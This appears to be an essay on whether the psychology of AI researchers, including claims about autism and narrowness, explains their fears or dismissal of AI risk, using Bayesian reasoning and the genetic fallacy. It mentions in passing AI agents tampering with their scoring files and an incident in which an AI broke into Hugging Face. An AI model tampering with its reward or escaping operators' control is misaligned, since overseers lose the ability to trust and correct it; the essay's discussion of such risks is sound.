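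Cegłowski also challenges the case for AI risk on its merits. He calls this the inside view, as opposed to the outside view, which means considering who is making an argument and in what setting. If visitors in robes and beads prove to you that a UFO is coming, you can tell from the outside view that they belong to a cult, however good the proof seems. He gives eleven arguments from the inside view before he turns to the outside view. One is that Stephen Hawking's intelligence wouldn't have helped him talk his cat into a carrier. Another is that complex minds probably have complex motives, so an AI that loved paperclips might write poems about them instead of turning people into them.

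The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that a complicated system can have a simple goal, as a company does when it tries to maximise its net present value.

MIRI's more general reply to the outside view is that a useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, you can mock them both equally well for being clowns, but only the second claim implies that 0 = 1. Similarly, many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

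This is good advice for people who can judge the arguments, but Cegłowski has reason to doubt that he is one of them. In his twenties he used to listen to a late-night radio show about conspiracies and UFOs while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he would arrive terrified. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", so the fact that an argument persuades him is weak evidence that it is right. The Wright brothers could also settle the question by flying, whereas predictions about advanced AI are difficult to test, which MIRI admits is a huge problem. Cegłowski had this difficulty in mind when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". The comparison was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because researchers can at least watch what an agent does when it has a chance to tamper with its score.

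### Insiders as witnesses

The science writer Philip Ball makes a newer version of the charge in response to the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) carries the claim, under its headline, that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball accepts that both men are sincere but objects to journalists treating them as authorities. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, an example Ball says he could have given himself without any inside knowledge. Ball adds that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

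Ball says more about the causes in a longer essay for Prospect. He argues that AI researchers have always had a strikingly different view of the human mind from the people who study it, and that the early ones thought chess was a good test of human-like intelligence. He also argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations are beyond everybody else, and now seems to believe it. This is close to the training version of the hypothesis, except that here the specialists' poor grasp of minds makes them too frightened.

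The obvious reply is that many people outside the companies are worried too. Bostrom and Russell made their names as academics, and Ball himself mentions that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, also cites the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, but he was acknowledging that researchers had raised the alarm, so his remark adds little independent judgement.

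Ball also says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. This is doubtful for predictions about the speed of AI progress, since Todd found that company leaders had recently done better than outside forecasters. It may be truer of predictions about what AI will achieve. Ball says drug developers are stunned when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggests that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

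Some of Ball's criticism doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. He is right that people should explain where their probabilities come from, though this applies to a sceptic's 0.1% as much as to Hubinger's 10%. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's poor security. Ball thinks the AI was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Someone who worries about AI would say that the need for attention is the whole problem, since an off switch only helps if someone notices a reason to use it.

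*On the Psychology of AI People* (Romero, 2025) lists three ways to interpret the insiders' alarm: they may be dishonest, right, or sincere but mistaken because of their unusual psychology. Ball mostly takes the third view. The list pairs dishonesty and unusual psychology with being wrong, but insiders with either trait can also be right. A company could warn of extinction purely for publicity and still be describing a real danger.

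### One trait and two opposite mistakes

In his talk, Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then the head of the MIT Media Lab, who told President Obama that the people building AI were mostly young white men "more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings". Ito worried that they trusted AI to sort out politics and society. Cegłowski used the quotation to attack people who fear AI, but much the same description appears in the "idiot savant" hypothesis as the reason researchers don't fear it enough.

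Either explanation can be tested if it stands alone. Suppose half of all broadly educated researchers are worried about AI. The hypothesis might predict that only 30% of narrow specialists are, while Cegłowski's explanation might predict 70%. If a survey of ten specialists then found three who were worried, the result would favour the hypothesis by:

(0.3³ × 0.7⁷) / (0.7³ × 0.3⁷) = (0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

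But if narrowness can lead people either to exaggerate AI's risks or to dismiss them, knowing that an engineer is narrow doesn't help predict whether she will be worried. Her narrowness could be used to explain whatever opinion she turned out to hold.

One way to rescue the idea is to suppose that narrow people go to extremes in both directions, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did when they pushed one big idea too far. Specialists would then give more risk estimates of 0.1% and of 50% than other people, and fewer in between. Researchers could check this by comparing the spread of survey answers instead of the average. But this version no longer implies that AI researchers as a group underestimate the danger, which was the point of the hypothesis.

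The other possibility is that narrowness has several parts with different effects. Years of working with programs that follow instructions might make people calm about AI, while a taste for long abstract arguments might make them worry. This seems plausible to me, and it would help explain why people on LessWrong, where polls found high AQ scores, are also so worried about AI. But then the explanation depends on what people have worked on and which arguments they trust, and "narrow" is a label for two nearly opposite habits.

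### Explaining a mistake before finding one

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis described a closely related habit, which he named "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). A Bulverist assumes you are wrong and goes straight to explaining how you became so silly. At the age of five, Ezekiel hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which is true whatever his reason for saying it. His mother replies that he only says so because he is a man.

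Lewis did not object to looking for the psychological causes of an error, as long as you have first shown by logic that it is an error. In the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), a reader quotes his point that every belief has causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists assume that they have reasons for their own beliefs, but that their opponents' beliefs have only causes that are not reasons.

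Of the three critics, Chiang comes closest to Bulverism. In his 2017 essay, he remarks that the strawberry story sounds absurd to most people, then moves almost at once to why technologists believe it. Cegłowski follows Lewis's order by arguing against the fear before explaining why people have it, whether or not his eleven arguments succeed. The "idiot savant" hypothesis has the same weakness as Chiang's essay if it starts by assuming that unworried researchers are wrong. None of this shows who is right about AI, because Chiang's conclusion could be true even if one argument for it is fallacious.

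### When the origin of a belief matters

Most people can't check the arguments about superintelligence themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who can. The origin of a person's belief is relevant to that decision when it shows that they would have believed the same thing whether or not it was true. Their belief could still be correct, as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees sometimes is, but the fact that they hold it wouldn't be evidence that it's true.

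Suppose you give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and then a researcher warns you about it. If she had an 80% chance of giving the warning in a world where the danger is real and a 20% chance in one where it isn't, your estimate should rise to:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If you then learn that she had an 80% chance of warning you in either case, the calculation becomes:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 5%

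Discrediting a warning about AI only removes a reason for worry, so it should return your concern to where it was before you heard the warning, and no lower. People who feel reassured when they hear that the alarm is just Silicon Valley's psychology are concluding more than the evidence allows.

Before he changed his mind, Krueger dismissed the risk because he was deferring to colleagues who often didn't know the arguments. They would have been just as calm if the danger had been real, and so would he, so his calm was no evidence of safety. An engineer might instead be unworried about one particular agent because she has checked its permissions and found that it can't reach the file with its score. She would have found out if the file had been within reach, so her calm is informative about that agent, even if she went into engineering because she finds machines easier than people.

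Suppose a researcher joins a company where everybody talks about the endgame, and within a year she is telling her friends that the chance of extinction is 10%. If she would have learned to scoff at the risk in a company of scoffers, her estimate reflects her colleagues' views. But suppose she had first written down a prediction that AI agents would leave their scorer alone, then ran the test, watched them tamper with it, and raised her estimate. If she would have lowered it had they left the scorer alone, her fear is some evidence about the risk, even if she only took up the subject because she is an anxious person. Szilard began thinking about chain reactions because a newspaper report annoyed him. MIRI similarly says that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by how impressed they are with his temperament.

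The test is fair to both sides, but it is hard to apply to strangers because it requires knowing what they would have thought in different circumstances. The best substitute is to check whether their opinions have changed with the evidence and to ask what would change their minds. A degree in mathematics or a high AQ score doesn't answer either question. The kind of claim also matters. Readers must take Hubinger's 10% figure largely on trust, so it is reasonable to ask how he arrived at it. Anyone can follow the argument about the chess robot for themselves, so Omohundro's personality matters little there.

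### Autism as a reproach

As a psychiatrist, Alexander is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows them well. He describes what happens when amateurs are less careful. A woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and somebody suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself. The husband turns out to have been abusing the children, and the clever interpretation kept people from taking her report seriously.

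Diagnosing autism in a public figure from a distance carries the same danger. An amateur has only interviews and social media posts, and will probably remember awkward answers better than charming ones. Even a high AQ score would be a poor guide to whether someone is autistic. A publicly announced diagnosis settles that question, but it doesn't show that autism explains the person's views on AI.

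In 2025 Simon Baron-Cohen, who helped create the AQ, discussed Silicon Valley with the host of the newsletter The Ink in *Autism, Silicon Valley, and the remaking of the world*. The host had approached him because of the debate about Musk. According to the host's summary, Baron-Cohen stressed that most autistic people struggle in a world that isn't yet hospitable to them. He also argued that a small number of very powerful people on the spectrum are applying their systematizing nature to the world, and that there may need to be more balance around them and more empathy in the making of AI.

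This is a cautious suggestion to include other people without excluding anyone, but it doesn't support the hypothesis. Whatever the truth about Musk's mind, he is a bad example of someone who can't see the danger, because Chiang quotes him telling America's governors in 2017 that AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". The talk of empathy is also easy to misuse. A comment after the summary goes in one sentence from being unable to recognise the effects of one's actions to wanting to harm people one disagrees with. When autistic people do have difficulty with empathy, it seems to be mainly in reading other people's thoughts, which is very different from cruelty.

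In *Automating autism* (2020), Os Keyes, who is autistic, examined how people who work on AI write about autism. Keyes collected 82 papers on using machine learning to diagnose autism, and the publicity and press coverage about Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for AI systems. Both sets of texts portrayed autistic people as asocial and unable to know or understand things, and therefore as lacking agency and even personhood. One paper mentioned their "serious problems with being creative". Another called the parents the "participants", although the autistic people in the study were as old as 17. With one exception, no autistic person spoke in the material about Daivergent.

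Keyes takes the agreement between two different settings as a sign that these portrayals are widespread in AI, but one company and one research subfield are too few to show how common they are. The study is mainly about who gets to count as a person who knows things, which bears directly on the cognitive-style version. If an autistic engineer says that AI is safe, somebody who believes this version can treat her opinion as a symptom. If she objects, they can treat the objection as a symptom too, so nothing she says about her own field could count in her favour.

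Keyes also describes a long tradition of depicting autistic people as robots or computers. That stereotype fits oddly with the hypothesis, because people who thought like machines ought to be unusually good at predicting them.

Rejecting the cognitive-style version because it is insulting would be another way of avoiding the evidence. But a mistaken claim of this kind does more harm than one about, say, economists, because autistic people already have trouble getting others to believe what they say about themselves. Anyone who makes such a claim in public should have better evidence than someone's awkwardness in an interview.

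### Who gets to build AI

People can worry that AI's builders are too much alike without diagnosing any of them. The worry is partly political, because the builders' decisions affect billions of people who had no say in them. That would be a fair complaint even if every decision were wise. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes in Prospect, wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies. A psychologist or a nurse on the team might have questioned the usual definitions of AGI, which Ball says tend to cover abilities that somebody can measure and grade. When he asks about empathy or emotional intelligence, he is usually told that those don't count.

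The other reason is statistical. People with the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting more of them doesn't help much. If each person's estimate has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose the typical error is 10 percentage points. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.5, averaging ten people's estimates reduces the error to 7.4 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 7.1. If the correlation is 0.1, averaging ten reduces it to 4.4. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why ten people who make different mistakes can be more accurate together than a thousand who tend to make the same ones, even if none of the ten is a better forecaster.

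Hiring people who look different won't achieve this if they all went to the same universities and read the same forums. Under the formula, differences between people help only when they lead to different errors, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly AI researchers' errors are correlated. If autistic and non-autistic engineers tend to overlook different things, a company that wants fewer blind spots has a reason to employ both.
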